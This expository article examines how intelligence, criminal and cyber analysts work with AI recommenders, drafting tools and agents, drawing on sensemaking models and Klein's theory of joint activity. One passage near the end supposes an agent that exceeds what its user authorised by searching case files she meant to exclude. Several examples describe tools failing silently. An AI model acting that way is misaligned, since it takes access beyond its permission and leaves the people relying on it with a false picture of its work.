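# Human-machine teamwork and trust in AI tools for analysts: joint activity and story representations

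## What do analysts do, and where do AI tools enter their work?

An analyst turns incomplete and conflicting information into a judgement that other people act on. Intelligence agencies employ analysts to assess foreign governments and armed groups, police forces to connect crimes with suspects, and companies to watch computer networks for intruders. Much of the software analysts use now recommends documents, alerts, hypotheses or next steps, which the analyst accepts or rejects. To study what makes this arrangement work, researchers on human-machine teamwork need a description of the analyst's job. Some of them treat analyst and program as parties to a joint activity, in which each one's actions depend on the other's. Others study stories, meaning structured accounts of who did what, when and why, as a form of information that people and programs can both use.

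### From question to report

The usual description of analysts' work comes from a 2005 paper by Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card of the Palo Alto Research Center. They treated analysis as sensemaking, the repeated work of gathering information, fitting it into an account and revising the account. They had also co-written *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993), which defined sensemaking as "searching for a representation and encoding data in that representation" to answer questions specific to a task. A representation can be as simple as a timeline or a table of who owns what. Some facts will not fit it, which pushes the analyst to try a different one.

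The 2005 model has two loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst searches her sources, puts anything that looks useful into a "shoebox", reads through it, and copies the passages that matter into an evidence file. In the sensemaking loop, she arranges the evidence in a schema (such as a timeline or a map of contacts), draws hypotheses from it, builds a case and presents the result. Each step adds structure and takes more effort. Pirolli (2006) explains in *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* that the process runs in both directions, since data can suggest a theory and a theory can lead the analyst to look for more data. *VisPile* (2025), which presents a research tool that uses language models, describes foraging as sorting documents into piles by topic, reading a pile for snippets about key people and events, then checking each snippet against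 documents in that pile and in others.

Pirolli calls the diagram notional. His report also includes interviews with ten US military analysts, who had ten years' experience on average. Researchers study firefighters and tank platoon leaders with methods that ask them to recall a hard decision. The interviewers had to rework such a method because analysts do not typically make the decisions. They sift and correlate information and write down what is known, and the person who receives the report decides. A bad recommendation from an AI tool can therefore cause harm through a reader who never saw the tool.

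Kang and Stasko (2014), in *Characterizing the intelligence analysis process through a longitudinal field study*, complain that the model, though popular with designers, lacks detail about real work. They followed three teams of students in the intelligence programme at Mercyhurst College for ten weeks, each with a real question from a client. The teams built a conceptual model of the question, collected sources, analysed them and produced a report, but not in that order. Collection went on into week nine, and the observers could not clearly tell which phase a team was in. The students did not face the bureaucracy and security clearances that professionals do, but their instructor saw no significant difference in how they worked. He also said that the way analysts think about a problem, which they seldom write down, drives their judgements far more than the data do. If he is right, a recommending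 tool with access only to an analyst's searches and files lacks the information that most affects the analyst's judgements.

Block, Bookner and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Perspectives on Information Passing in the Intelligence Community*, studied how material reaches analysts and where it goes afterwards. They interviewed 16 people with between six months and 26 years of analyst experience, for about an hour each, during a summer programme that aimed to build software for writing each analyst a tailored daily report. Some analysts start the day from emails and formal requests, while others get a "hair on fire" visit that reorders their work. Interviewees repeatedly said that there is too much to read, and that finished reports "die" in databases because no notification goes out or because the people who would care miss it. A report often reaches the right reader through a phone call,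 or a chat across a cubicle wall, with a colleague who knows her interests and can walk her through the document.

These findings are tentative because the team took notes but made no recordings, had finished only a first round of coding, and reported points that may have come up in only one interview. Still, they describe the gap that designers of document recommenders hope to fill. Recommenders have a high standard to meet, since the colleague on the phone provides both the document and the reason to read it.

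### Intelligence, criminal and cyber analysts

Block and colleagues kept hearing the line "If you speak to one analyst, you have spoken to one analyst." The field matters too.

An intelligence analyst may work on a strategic question for weeks or years. One of Pirolli's interviewees had to assess whether President Estrada of the Philippines would stay in office, and found 80% of what he needed in open sources. A tactical question may concern one ship in one area, and the answer may be out of date within a day. At both levels, the people under study may be trying to deceive the analyst. A criminal analyst searches records for relevant ones and keeps considering several explanations until one identifies the offender. The person she names may be able to contest her findings in court.

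Cyber analysts start from a large number of machine-generated alerts, and their work is the closest to action, since someone has to decide quickly whether to block, patch or wait. *Recommender Systems for the Department of Defense and Intelligence Community* (Gadepally, Hancock and colleagues, 2016) says that about 25 new software vulnerabilities were reported per working day in 2015, and cites a survey in which 62% of organisations said their security teams were too small. It also describes the breach at the retailer Target, where security software reported the breach but the company ignored the report along with many false alarms.

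### The tools, and what is in use

*Toward a Deeper Understanding of Data Analysis* points out that the 2005 model has no component for tools such as visualisations. The model does suggest where tools could help, though. Rojo's *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology*, a set of course slides on the 2005 paper, lists four improvements: less time scanning documents, easier follow-up searches, a wider range of hypotheses, and more attention to evidence that would disprove the favourite one.

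A document recommender works on the scanning. A search engine waits for a query, whereas a recommender pushes material at the user on the strength of past behaviour. Gadepally and colleagues work through a small example. Five analysts rate documents from 1 to 5. Analyst 1 has rated four documents, with an average of 4, and has not seen documents 5 and 6. The program compares her ratings with everyone else's, after subtracting each person's average so that generous and harsh markers become comparable. Analysts 2 and 4 come out most like her, with similarity scores of 0.85 and 0.71 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Their own averages are 2.17 and 3.33. Her predicted rating for a document *d* is then her average, plus the weighted amount by which those two people liked *d* more or less than they usually like things:

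predicted rating = 4 + [0.85 × (Analyst 2's rating of *d* − 2.17) + 0.71 × (Analyst 4's rating of *d* − 3.33)] ÷ (0.85 + 0.71)

Analysts 2 and 4 gave document 5 a 3 and a 4, which yields about 4.8. They gave document 6 a 1 and a 2, which yields 2.76 by the article's formula, although the article prints 2.97. The program recommends document 5.

That sum doesn't use the contents of either document, so the accurate explanation for a recommendation is that two people with similar tastes found the document useful. Recommenders that compare topics need a different explanation. Agencies also lack a measure, comparable to a shop's sales, of whether a recommendation helped their mission.

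Alert ranking applies the same idea to a queue, sorting incoming alerts or vulnerabilities so that the urgent ones come first. Gadepally and colleagues imagine a system that proposes patching a severe flaw immediately but delaying the patch for a minor one if it would disrupt users. They stress that this filtering only prioritises items and doesn't delete any. But if analysts never reach the end of the queue, ranking an item low has nearly the same effect as deleting it.

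Report drafting is a newer use and depends on language models. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The headline of Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes a claim about the absence of humans that does not appear in Defense One's article, which also doesn't give the report's subject or assess its quality. Ellis also described planned AI "coworkers" that would draft key judgements, edit, compare drafts with the profession's tradecraft standards, and flag trends for analysts to review. The agency aims to build them into all of its analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor.

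An agent goes further by running a search, reading the results and choosing its next search without waiting for instructions. Ellis expects CIA officers to manage teams of agents within a decade. The CIA's plans are much like a system that the National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) envisioned. That system would learn from an analyst's searches, alert two analysts whose inquiries overlapped, search the data for evidence for and against a hypothesis, and draft the report once the analyst had chosen a hypothesis.

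The agencies have confirmed more modest uses of AI. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that the CIA tested 300 AI projects over the past year, in areas such as data processing and translation. According to Semafor, the CIA and Britain's MI6 were already using AI in 2024. These articles don't show how often analysts act on an AI tool's recommendations.

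Language models may also change how analysts work. Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026), in *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, gave GPT-4 ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot and compared its output with an earlier study of crowd workers. The crowd had picked out 17 relevant facts, all in full detail. GPT-4 touched on six when asked outright for hypotheses, none in full, and on nine when led through the task step by step, five in full. It did better on hypotheses when asked outright, covering ten of the 15 in the answer key, six of them in full, against four for the crowd. When led step by step, it covered only three.

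The model also tended to merge the steps, forming hypotheses while it was still extracting facts. An analyst would use the evidence file to check a hypothesis, but here the file contains little evidence. The study is preliminary and GPT-4 is several generations old, so the missed facts may not be a good guide to how current systems perform. The merged steps are more worrying, because a better model could merge them too and sound more convincing.

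### Trust, reliance and the port record

In a hypothetical case, a government analyst has to report on whether a shipping company is evading sanctions. She has the company's list of ships, their broadcast positions and a folder of customs papers. While she is reading, a tool recommends a record from a port she had not searched. According to the record, a tanker that is not on the company's list unloaded there. She would probably never have found this record on her own. She can follow it up, set it aside, or try to find out why the tool recommended it.

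An analyst's trust in an AI tool is her attitude that it will help in an uncertain situation where it could fail her. Suppose its last few recommendations were good, and she expects this one to be good too. If she is wrong, she loses an afternoon or casts suspicion on a blameless company. If she could check every record instantly and effortlessly, she would hardly need to trust the tool.

Reliance is what an analyst does with a recommendation, and it may not reflect her trust in the tool at all. For example, a cyber analyst may think her alert-ranking tool is poor because it has twice put a real intrusion near the bottom of the list, but still work through alerts in ranked order because her employer requires it. Researchers who looked only at her clicks could wrongly conclude that she trusts the tool completely, while those who used only a questionnaire would learn that she distrusts it but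 could miss that she follows its ranking.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the tool is on the task at hand. If the shipping tool matches English ship names well and transliterated names badly, a calibrated analyst readily accepts matches for English names and double-checks the transliterated ones. An analyst who trusts both equally is miscalibrated, even if her level of trust suits the tool's average performance. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. The article does not measure this effect, but the worry is reasonable because a language model's prose can be just as smooth when the content is wrong.

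Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand why a tool produced a given output. A program that flags every ship whose position signal stops for more than twelve hours is highly interpretable, because anyone who knows the rule can tell why it flagged a ship.

An explanation is information the tool gives about the reasons for one output or about how it works in general. Suppose a line beside the port record reads, "This tanker has the same registered address as the company." That gives the analyst a useful lead if the addresses do match. But if the program ranked the record highly because analysts with similar reading habits had opened it, and a separate component added the line afterwards, she has an explanation but still does not understand why the record appeared.

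## What does it mean for an analyst and a program to work jointly?

In the shipping case, a tool recommended a port record that the analyst would probably never have found, and she has to decide what to do with it. Both have contributed to the inquiry, but that doesn't necessarily mean they are working jointly. Researchers studying what else joint work requires have built on a theory of conversation.

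### Clark's theory of conversation

Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford University, saw talking as a joint action, which several people perform in coordination with each other. In *Using language* (1996), he compares it to a piano duet. When he plays alone, he decides when to start, how fast to go and when to slow down. When his friend Michael plays the other part, each of those decisions also depends on Michael. Someone who heard only Clark's part might notice no difference between the solo and the duet, but Clark is doing something different in the duet because he fits each note to Michael's playing.

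In Clark's account of speech, the listener works at every level, attending to the speaker's sounds, identifying his words and working out what he means. Clark was arguing against the view that one person encodes an idea and sends it, and the other decodes it. The two parties' actions don't have to be alike. A clerk who slips a shoe onto a customer's foot and the customer who extends the foot are acting jointly. So a program that sorts a million port records and an analyst who judges one of them could also be acting jointly under this theory.

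Speakers choose their words for the person they are addressing, so an overhearer has to guess at more of the meaning. Analysts are often in the overhearer's position with their software. For example, a similarity score of 0.85 is useful to the engineer who tuned the recommender, but it may mean very little to the analyst reading the document.

Speakers can be brief because they have common ground, which means the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share, together with the process of keeping them shared. When Alan points at a sidewalk and asks Barbara, "Did you see my dog run by here?", she can work out which dog and which sidewalk he means. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, argued that people need to update their common ground moment by moment. This is easiest face to face, where they can see, hear and interrupt each other without delay. A recommendation on a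 screen is more like a letter, because the analyst may frown at an irrelevant record but the program doesn't detect it.

In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004), Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, who study decision-making and automation, extended the theory beyond conversation, using relay races, driving in traffic and the coaching of high school football teams as comparisons. They warn that conversation is only a partial model, since it has no equivalent of a split-second baton pass or of taking orders from a coach. Some earlier definitions of coordination required a common goal, but the traffic example led the researchers to loosen that requirement. Drivers on a highway are going to different places and will never meet, yet they coordinate because each accepts some restraint in exchange for a safe trip.

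### Intention and interdependence

Klein and colleagues set two criteria for a joint activity. The parties must intend to work together, and each party's actions must depend on the other's.

The first criterion requires an intention to produce something that neither party would have produced alone, which excludes cases where one party does everything. The intention can be grudging, since people work together for reasons that include speed, necessity, the chance to catch each other's errors, and the boss's orders. An analyst who uses an alert-ranking tool only because her employer requires it can therefore meet the criterion, though it is much less clear that the tool can.

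Interdependence is easier to check. Two musicians playing the same piece in different rooms are not playing a duet, and two researchers who each write half a paper and then combine the halves have worked in parallel. According to *Reconsidering Clark's Theory in CSCW*, an article on computer-supported cooperative work, *Using language* draws here on the economist Thomas Schelling. His "coordination problems" arise when people share interests and each person's actions depend on the others'.

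An analyst may depend on a tool that ranks port records every night, but if nothing she does that day affects the ranking, the work is not joint. The document recommender that Gadepally and colleagues describe comes a little closer, because her ratings change what it later recommends to her and her colleagues. But a rating of 2 out of 5 doesn't show whether she found the document irrelevant or had already read it. A search agent that asked her which it was, and changed its next search accordingly, would depend on her much more fully.

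### The two-car convoy

Parties to a joint activity also need what Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact, a usually tacit agreement to support coordination, align goals to some degree and signal when one can no longer take part. Klein and colleagues explain it with an example simplified from a 1991 article by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque.

Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way. Alice does, and she is going somewhere near his home, so he can follow her. If she doesn't know that he is following, she may lose him by running a red light or speeding through traffic. Problems may also arise if a friend arranges it for them. If Bob isn't sure that Alice agreed and then sees her take one side street after another, he may decide that she is lost and give up, while Alice circles back to look for him. Or Bob may make one wrong turn, and Alice may conclude that he knows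 the way from there and stop leading him.

They can fix this by talking before they leave. Once they have agreed, Alice slows down, stays in her lane when traffic is heavy, and skips a shortcut that would be hard to follow. Either of them may still drop out, but has to tell the other. They also have to watch for misunderstandings and correct them all the way home, because they renew the Compact as they go.

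Many analysts work jointly with a tool under an arrangement that somebody else made. A vendor tells the agency that the tool "monitors port records", the agency tells the analyst, and she starts to rely on it. Suppose one port then changes its file format and the tool can no longer read the records. If no warning appears on her screen, the tool has in effect stopped doing its part of the joint work without notifying her. She sees no new records from that port and concludes that no ships of interest have called there.

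### Predictability, common ground and direction

Her conclusion would have been reasonable if the tool had been working. Klein and colleagues point out that when the parties share a script, even inaction carries information. If a partner who always does X on seeing Y isn't doing X, there is probably no Y. This inference is one benefit of mutual predictability, each party's ability to anticipate the other well enough to plan its own actions, but it is also how a silent failure does the most damage.

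A flight-simulator study by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, which the 2004 chapter retells, gives an example of this. Pilots entered the altitude limits for a landing on one runway into the cockpit automation. An air traffic controller then switched them to the parallel runway. The limits still applied, and a human copilot would have kept to them. But when the pilots entered the new runway, the system deleted the limits, and the only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Four of 18 experienced pilots never noticed or understood what had happened. Of the 14 who did, 12 noticed too late to keep the aircraft within the limits.

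An analyst could run into the same problem. She restricts a search to tankers that unloaded after January, then changes the company name in the search, and the software drops the date filter. Every record she sees afterwards is accurate, but she wrongly believes the results are still limited to tankers that unloaded after January.

Common ground is the main source of predictability. In a relay race, the incoming runner only has to say "stick" for the next runner to put a hand back, because both know what the word means. Klein and colleagues, following Clark, divide common ground by its source. The parties bring some of it with them: general knowledge, the conventions of the trade, and what they know about each other's training and habits. The shipping analyst knows that owners rename ships, and may have learned from a colleague that the tool matches transliterated names badly. The tool has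 its index, its matching rules and whatever else its builders put in. It has no information about why her office wants the report or how sure her readers need to be.

Common ground also grows through "public events so far", meaning what the parties have done together since they started. Once surgeons have cut some tissue, they have fewer options left, and everyone in the room has to know that. An inquiry has a similar history. For example, an analyst may have ruled out two subsidiaries and decided to treat one port's records as unreliable. A new colleague would need a briefing on this work, as would a program that starts each session from nothing. A record of the earlier work might supply that briefing.

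The rest comes from the current state of the work, such as the pieces on a chessboard or the ships on a map. But two parties can look at the same scene and wrongly assume they see the same thing in it. Military planners hoped that one large map, the "common operating picture", would give a command post common ground. In an exercise, a brigade commander heard about a critical event over his radio and saw it appear on the map. He could not tell whether a particular staff officer had seen it, so he radioed the officer to point it out. A dashboard that an analyst and a program both use has the same weakness, because the program can keep it up to date without any information about which changes the analyst has noticed.

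The parties don't need identical knowledge, since they have different roles and reconciling different views can improve the work. According to Klein and colleagues, they most need to know each other's roles, routines, skills and goals, as well as each other's "stance", which includes fatigue, time pressure and competing priorities. An analyst with a week to spare may welcome a long shot that would only annoy her an hour before a deadline.

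The last requirement is directability, the capacity of one party to change what another is doing as conditions change. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, pair it with observability. Users have to see what an automated system is doing and will do next, and be able to redirect it fluently when they see a need to. The two depend on each other. An analyst can't steer a search agent away from the wrong company if she doesn't learn which company it is searching until it has finished. The program can also redirect the analyst, since a port record it recommends may lead her to a line of inquiry she had not planned.

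### Phases and their costs

People coordinate one phase at a time. Each phase has an entry, a body and an exit. The exit often causes trouble because each party needs evidence that the phase is over. A person who presses an elevator button wants to see a light come on. When a colleague finishes explaining something, the listener nods or paraphrases it, and both move on.

Software can leave it unclear whether a joint activity has ended, and why. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to find every port where a tanker unloaded, and four records appear. There may be only four, or the search may still be running, or it may have stopped at a time limit or failed on a port whose records require a password. The analyst would draw a different conclusion in each case, but they may all look the same on the screen.

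Settling such things takes effort on top of the work itself, and Klein and colleagues describe several of these coordination costs. The analyst has to wait for the agent to match names before she can start on ownership. She spends time phrasing the request and checking that the result answers it. If she changes the period of interest, the agent may already have gone through the wrong year. When a ship appears in her draft that should not be there, she has more possible causes to check than if she worked alone, since the port may have made the mistake, the program may have mismatched the name, or she may have set the wrong filter.

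The effort of working jointly can outweigh the benefits. A relay team could put 24 fresh runners around a 400-metre track, but the handoffs would lose more time than the fresh runners saved. *Beyond Visual Analytics*, by Wenskovitch, Fallon and colleagues, points out that programs which learn from their users create extra work, because someone has to teach them and then check whether the lesson had the desired effect. An analyst learns almost nothing about her own subject by correcting an image classifier that confuses vehicles with trees.

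Leaving out confirmations and status messages saves effort at first, but it makes a breakdown more likely, and the parties then have to deal with the consequences. Help can also create more work than it saves. Klein and colleagues use the example of washing dishes with a five-year-old, where the job changes from washing to supervising, to show how automation changes the nature of a task. If an agency counts only the search time that a program saves, it will overlook the time the analyst now spends checking.

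### The port record on the action ladder

Clark describes communication as a ladder of actions. In the version that Klein and colleagues use, the recipient of a message has to attend to it, perceive its contents, understand it and act on it. They illustrate these four steps with an email. The port record can also fail at each step.

**Attend.** The record appears ninth in a side panel while the analyst is absorbed in the customs papers. If she never looks at the panel, she has not effectively received the recommendation, even though the tool's log lists it as delivered.

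**Perceive.** Suppose she does open the record to see what kind of document it is. It is an unloading record, and because she already has forty of those, she closes it before she gets to the tanker's name.

**Understand.** For Clark, understanding means recognising what a speaker meant. Later the analyst reads the whole record and learns which tanker unloaded there and when, but she can still misunderstand the recommendation. She takes it as a sign that the tanker belongs to the company, when the program ranked the record highly because analysts with similar reading habits had opened it. She has words and a ranking, but it is doubtful that anyone meant anything by showing them to her.

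An analyst decides to spend an afternoon investigating a tanker. Outside the program, she phones a contact at the port and starts tracing the owner. The program logs only that she opened the tanker's record and closed it after 90 seconds, as it would have if she had lost interest. It may then rank similar records lower when she wants to see more of them.

A response on a high rung of the ladder is good evidence that the lower ones were reached. If the analyst asks who owned the tanker in March, she must have read the record. Inferring upwards is risky, because someone who has received a message may not have read it, and someone who has read it may not have understood it. Clicks and reading times are easy to collect but sit near the bottom of the ladder, so a recommender that treats them as approval repeatedly makes this risky inference.

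The 2004 paper describes a kind of failure found so often that it was given a name, the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. One party believes that the other knows something. The other doesn't know it, doesn't realize that he should, and so doesn't ask. The first party takes his silence as confirmation. For instance, Gary had given a presentation in Scotland and asked Veronica to send it to his colleague Dave, so that Dave could repeat it in Vienna. Veronica sent the slides, but Gary had also meant the handouts for an exercise, which were in another file. Nobody saw a problem until Gary dropped by the day before Dave's trip and found him putting together exercise materials from scratch.

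The port record could lead to the same mistake. The analyst assumes that the tool checked the tanker's ownership before recommending the record, as a colleague would have. But the tool has no ownership data and wasn't designed to run that check, so it doesn't warn her that the check is missing. She takes the lack of a warning as a good sign and interprets the next few recommendations based on a link that nobody has established.

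Asking for feedback may not help if the question is vague. In another simulator study, the crew saw signs of a fuel leak in one wing but suspected a faulty gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would unbalance the aircraft and asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. He said no. The plane was handling poorly, but he could keep it level, and he assumed the others knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to confirm it. A button labeled "Was this useful?" can produce similarly misleading answers. An analyst may press "no" because she already had the record, and the program will count her answer against the record even though it was exactly right.

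Klein and colleagues doubt that having people report back would prevent many of these failures, because Veronica would have reported on the handouts only if she was already unsure about them, and then she could have asked. They think Gary should have explained that his purpose was for Dave to run the same session in Vienna. For an analyst, this suggests telling the tool what the inquiry is for, if the tool can use that information. The request "Find ships that this company may control without listing them" rules out more misunderstandings than a ship's name does.

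### Can a program enter a Compact?

By the 2004 standard, an agent entering a Basic Compact must understand and accept the joint goals and its own role, signal when it is unable or unwilling to take part, and understand such signals from others. Software agents could already do a little of this among themselves, for example by notifying the group when one of them failed. But Klein and colleagues thought no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the kind of Compact that humans have with each other. At best, they thought, future agents might be team members in the way a young child can be, literal-minded and poor at anticipating what others need.

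William Clancey, a researcher on human-agent systems, went further and objected to the words "teamwork" and "collaboration". He argued that true collaboration requires a kind of consciousness that lets one have a personal project and not just a task, so he called agents "assistants". Klein and colleagues sympathised but kept the words because thinking about teamwork might lead designers to build systems that surprise people less. Klein and Woods give designers a fuller list in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity*.

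One of their arguments is now out of date. They wrote that a route-finding website can offer the fastest or the shortest route but cannot find the least confusing one, because that depends on which landmarks the traveller knows. A current language model can ask the traveller which ones she knows. But Lynn, Latiff and colleagues (2024) still consider common ground between humans and AI "relatively impoverished" and AI a tool. They argue that people form and refine concepts during a conversation, and that machines need something like that capacity before people and machines can understand a situation in the same way.

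The harder part of the Compact is commitment. Alice gives up a shortcut for Bob's sake, and he can hold her to account if she drives off. Clark, following the sociologist Erving Goffman, distinguishes the people who voice and write a statement from its "principal", whose position it expresses. When a spokeswoman reads out a statement that an aide wrote for the Secretary of State, the Secretary is the principal. If a language model writes "This tanker belongs to the company", it has produced the words, but there is no obvious principal, because neither the vendor nor the analysts whose clicks pushed the record up the list will vouch for the claim. An analyst who copies the sentence into her report becomes its principal.

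The Compact therefore makes two kinds of demand. The first is for behavior that engineers can build into a program, such as announcing when it loses a data source, keeping to a filter or reporting that a search is incomplete. Alice does these things for Bob, and they help an analyst whether or not the program has any real commitment behind them. The second is to accept a goal and be answerable for dropping it, which for now falls to the people who build, buy and use the program.

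### Functions before manners

In 2019, researchers working on software for intelligence agencies made a similar division. They envisioned "machine analytic assistants" that would assemble searches and other analytics for an analyst, summarise the results and suggest follow-up work. To see how much of human teamwork these assistants needed, the researchers used a framework by Eduardo Salas and colleagues, who had reviewed two decades of studies of human teams. Its five factors are leadership, monitoring each other's performance, backing each other up, adaptability, and an orientation towards the team. These factors are linked by shared mental models, mutual trust, and communication in which the receiver confirms the message.

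Much of the list also applied to an analyst and a machine assistant. If they can monitor each other's work, they can catch each other's errors, and if each has a good model of what the other needs, they can exchange less information and share it sooner. Backing each other up under a heavy workload fit poorly, because the researchers expected analyst and assistant to do different kinds of work that neither could take over from the other. They also found it hard to imagine a person relieving an overloaded machine.

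They rejected mutual trust for a different reason. People on a team need it partly because a teammate may put his own interests first, and software, they argued, has no interests. An analyst can still trust a tool, but the tool does not trust the analyst in return, and there are no social consequences for treating a partner badly.

The researchers therefore advised designers to start with the functions that coordination requires, then compare ways of providing them. For instance, an analyst needs to know when a search has ended. A human colleague would tell her, but a program could show a status line, and the better method is whichever lets her work faster and make fewer mistakes. The researchers also saw a place for dialogue, including arguments between analyst and assistant over what a finding means, but they cautioned against assuming that the most human-like method will work best. Their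 proposal rests on reasoning rather than experimental results, so designers would still need to test it.

### Teammate or tool?

Others would drop the team comparison. McCarthy (2024) reviews the dispute in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*. Ben Shneiderman, the leading advocate of treating AI as a tool, holds that the word "teammate" encourages designers to imitate human abilities when they should exploit what computers do differently, and that it blurs human responsibility. He wants powerful tools that people can predict, control and take responsibility for. Advait Sarkar adds that nobody speaks of a carpenter collaborating with a hammer.

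Defenders of the teammate model reply that this argument confuses two ideas. A teammate of humans cooperates with people on interdependent work, while a human teammate is a person or something just as capable, and one can call a machine the first without claiming it is the second. Some defenders point to dogs, which hunt, search for survivors and sniff out bombs with people without thinking like them. They also complain that the tool camp picks easy cases, such as cameras and satellite navigation, which are nothing like a long, cognitively demanding task. Where machines fall short of human teammates, for example in their models of a situation and of themselves, many researchers see no reason why this should be permanent.

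Search dogs are a good answer to the objection that a program, like a hammer, is only a tool and can't be a teammate. The comparison is weaker on responsibility, because the handler has to explain a search dog's mistakes. Anyone who calls an analyst's program a teammate still needs to say who will explain the program's mistakes.

Wenskovitch and colleagues argue for programs that act as teammates in data analysis. They say a program that learns from the analyst and suggests patterns she had not asked about behaves less like a tool and gives her new roles. She may explore without a clear question, investigate a specific one, teach the program, or judge its conclusions. She gives up some control in each role. The researchers take this loss of control seriously because people who have handed a task to automation struggle to understand the situation when the automation fails, and they struggle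 more when they have handed over more.

A third camp avoids both labels and measures how well people and machines perform as a unit. McCarthy adopts its methods, though he finds the teammate metaphor compelling. In one study he cites, by Duros and colleagues (2019), chemists and a machine-learning system identified compounds with certain properties. The chemists alone were right about 66% of the time and the system alone about 72%. When the chemists' intuition guided which data the system gathered, accuracy rose to about 76%. This is a modest gain from one laboratory task, and McCarthy admits that there have been few measurable examples of such gains.

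Labels may matter more for users. According to McCarthy, people readily attribute minds and intentions to machines, so designers should assume that users will see an AI system as a teammate anyway. If he is right, an analyst will tend to expect a Compact from any program that writes fluently, including a warning when it drops out. Designers who think of the program as a tool should be especially concerned about this, because she may not check whether the warning is missing.

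### What has changed since 2019

The 2019 researchers assumed that machine assistants would manage only rudimentary analysis and reporting. They expected this to last because the laws that govern intelligence work depend heavily on context and a failure could be disastrous. Their assumption about ability looks out of date, given the CIA's AI-generated report and its planned "coworkers" for drafting key judgements, although the quality of that report is unknown. Their reasoning about law and risk has held up better, since the CIA still expects its analysts to review what the software flags.

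This change affects the two factors that fitted badly. If a program can draft key judgements, then analyst and program do some of the same work, and an analyst with too much to do can pass some of it to the program. The danger comes when the program hands the work back. Klein and colleagues describe automation that silently compensates as ice builds up on a wing, until the automation reaches its limits and the crew takes over an aircraft already in trouble. An analyst would be in a similar position if she took over a program's half-finished draft and an early mistake about a ship's owner ran through it.

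Mutual trust also needs reconsidering, because an agent can exceed what its user authorised without having any interests of its own. It might, for instance, search files that she meant to keep out of the inquiry. The absence of interests is therefore less reassuring than it seemed in 2019. People on a team need to trust that their partners will keep to what they agreed. An analyst who gives an agent access to her case files needs the same trust, with grounds for it that do not depend on the agent's good intentions.

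## Why must analysts be able to trust and interpret a recommendation?

An analyst can't count on a program to have good intentions, but she could have grounds for trusting it if she knows why it recommended a particular item or how reliable it is on the task at hand. The shipping analyst would know why if she learned that the port record came up because the tanker and the company share an address. She would know how reliable the tool is if someone had checked its last hundred address matches and found that ninety were correct. Neither kind of knowledge can replace the other, because the tool could have a sensible reason for recommending this record and still miss half of the relevant ones, or have a good history and still be wrong about this tanker.

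### Why this item, and is the tool reliable here?

*Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis* (Baber, McCormick and Apperley, 2021) deals mainly with the first question. The report was written for CREST, a British research centre on security threats partly funded by the UK's security and intelligence agencies, and draws on a literature review and two workshops held in London in late 2019. Baber and colleagues say that two parties have explained something when they agree on which features of a situation matter and why. They describe a cluster of features, a belief about why the cluster occurs, and a policy that justifies the belief and relates it to action.

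Suppose the tool finds that a tanker shares the company's address and switches off its position signal near sanctioned ports. Those features form a cluster. The belief might be that owners do this to hide a ship, and the policy might be to trace the owner of any ship with both features. An analyst could accept the cluster but reject the belief because she knows the address belongs to an agent who registers hundreds of unrelated companies. Agreement depends on both the analyst's knowledge and the tool's information, so an explanation that satisfies a veteran may be useless to a newcomer.

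CREST's *AI and System Developers* (2021), a guide based on the report, describes probing a model with "what if" questions. Someone refused a loan could ask, "What if my outgoings were lower?" The shipping analyst could likewise ask whether the record would still rank highly without the shared address. These ideas came from reading and discussion, so they show what an explanation might contain but not whether it would improve her decisions.

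The second question is harder to answer from a single item. An intelligence official told Federal News Network that people who use speech-to-text software may need to know which dialects it was tested on. A program trained mostly on one dialect will be much less accurate with another dialect of the same language. An analyst who doesn't speak the language would get a fluent transcript either way. CREST's *AI and Senior Managers* (2021) also warns that a model built on data from one period may not produce relevant results later. Shipowners who evade sanctions, for example, have a strong incentive to change their methods.

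### Answering for the judgement

When a reader challenges a report, the analyst has to defend it. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, a 2021 conference paper by Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong, describes interviews with six experienced analysts in UK Defence Intelligence. In video calls of 30 to 45 minutes, a single interviewer asked each analyst to recount a memorable task from start to finish. One researcher sorted the answers into themes, and each analyst then checked a diagram of their own account.

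Four of the six interviewees described keeping a trail back to their sources. One wanted to be able to answer if somebody asked a month or three years later, "why did you say that?" Another had colleagues play devil's advocate, and treated any point that couldn't be justified as a sign that the analysis needed more work. A tool's ranking would not be enough to justify a point to those colleagues. Hepenstal and colleagues conclude that analysts can't use their expertise when a system gives a result without its reasoning. The interviews were about analysis in general, so this conclusion about AI is the researchers' inference.

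US intelligence agencies have formal rules for justifying a judgement. In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, Congress required evaluations of the agencies' reports, including how well they express uncertainty, according to a research brief from the National Intelligence University. The detailed requirements are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The directive requires analysts to be objective, independent of politics and timely, to use all available sources, and to follow nine standards of tradecraft.

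Several of the nine standards affect how an analyst can use a recommendation. She has to describe the quality of her sources and methods, and a program that chose much of what she read is arguably part of her method. She also has to separate information from assumptions and judgements. If the tool displays "linked to the company" beside the tanker's name, she needs to know whether a registry recorded that link or the program inferred it. Otherwise she may report an inference as a fact. Another standard requires her to explain changes from earlier judgements. A software update could reorder her search results and change her conclusion without any new evidence, and she could not explain the change unless she knew about the update.

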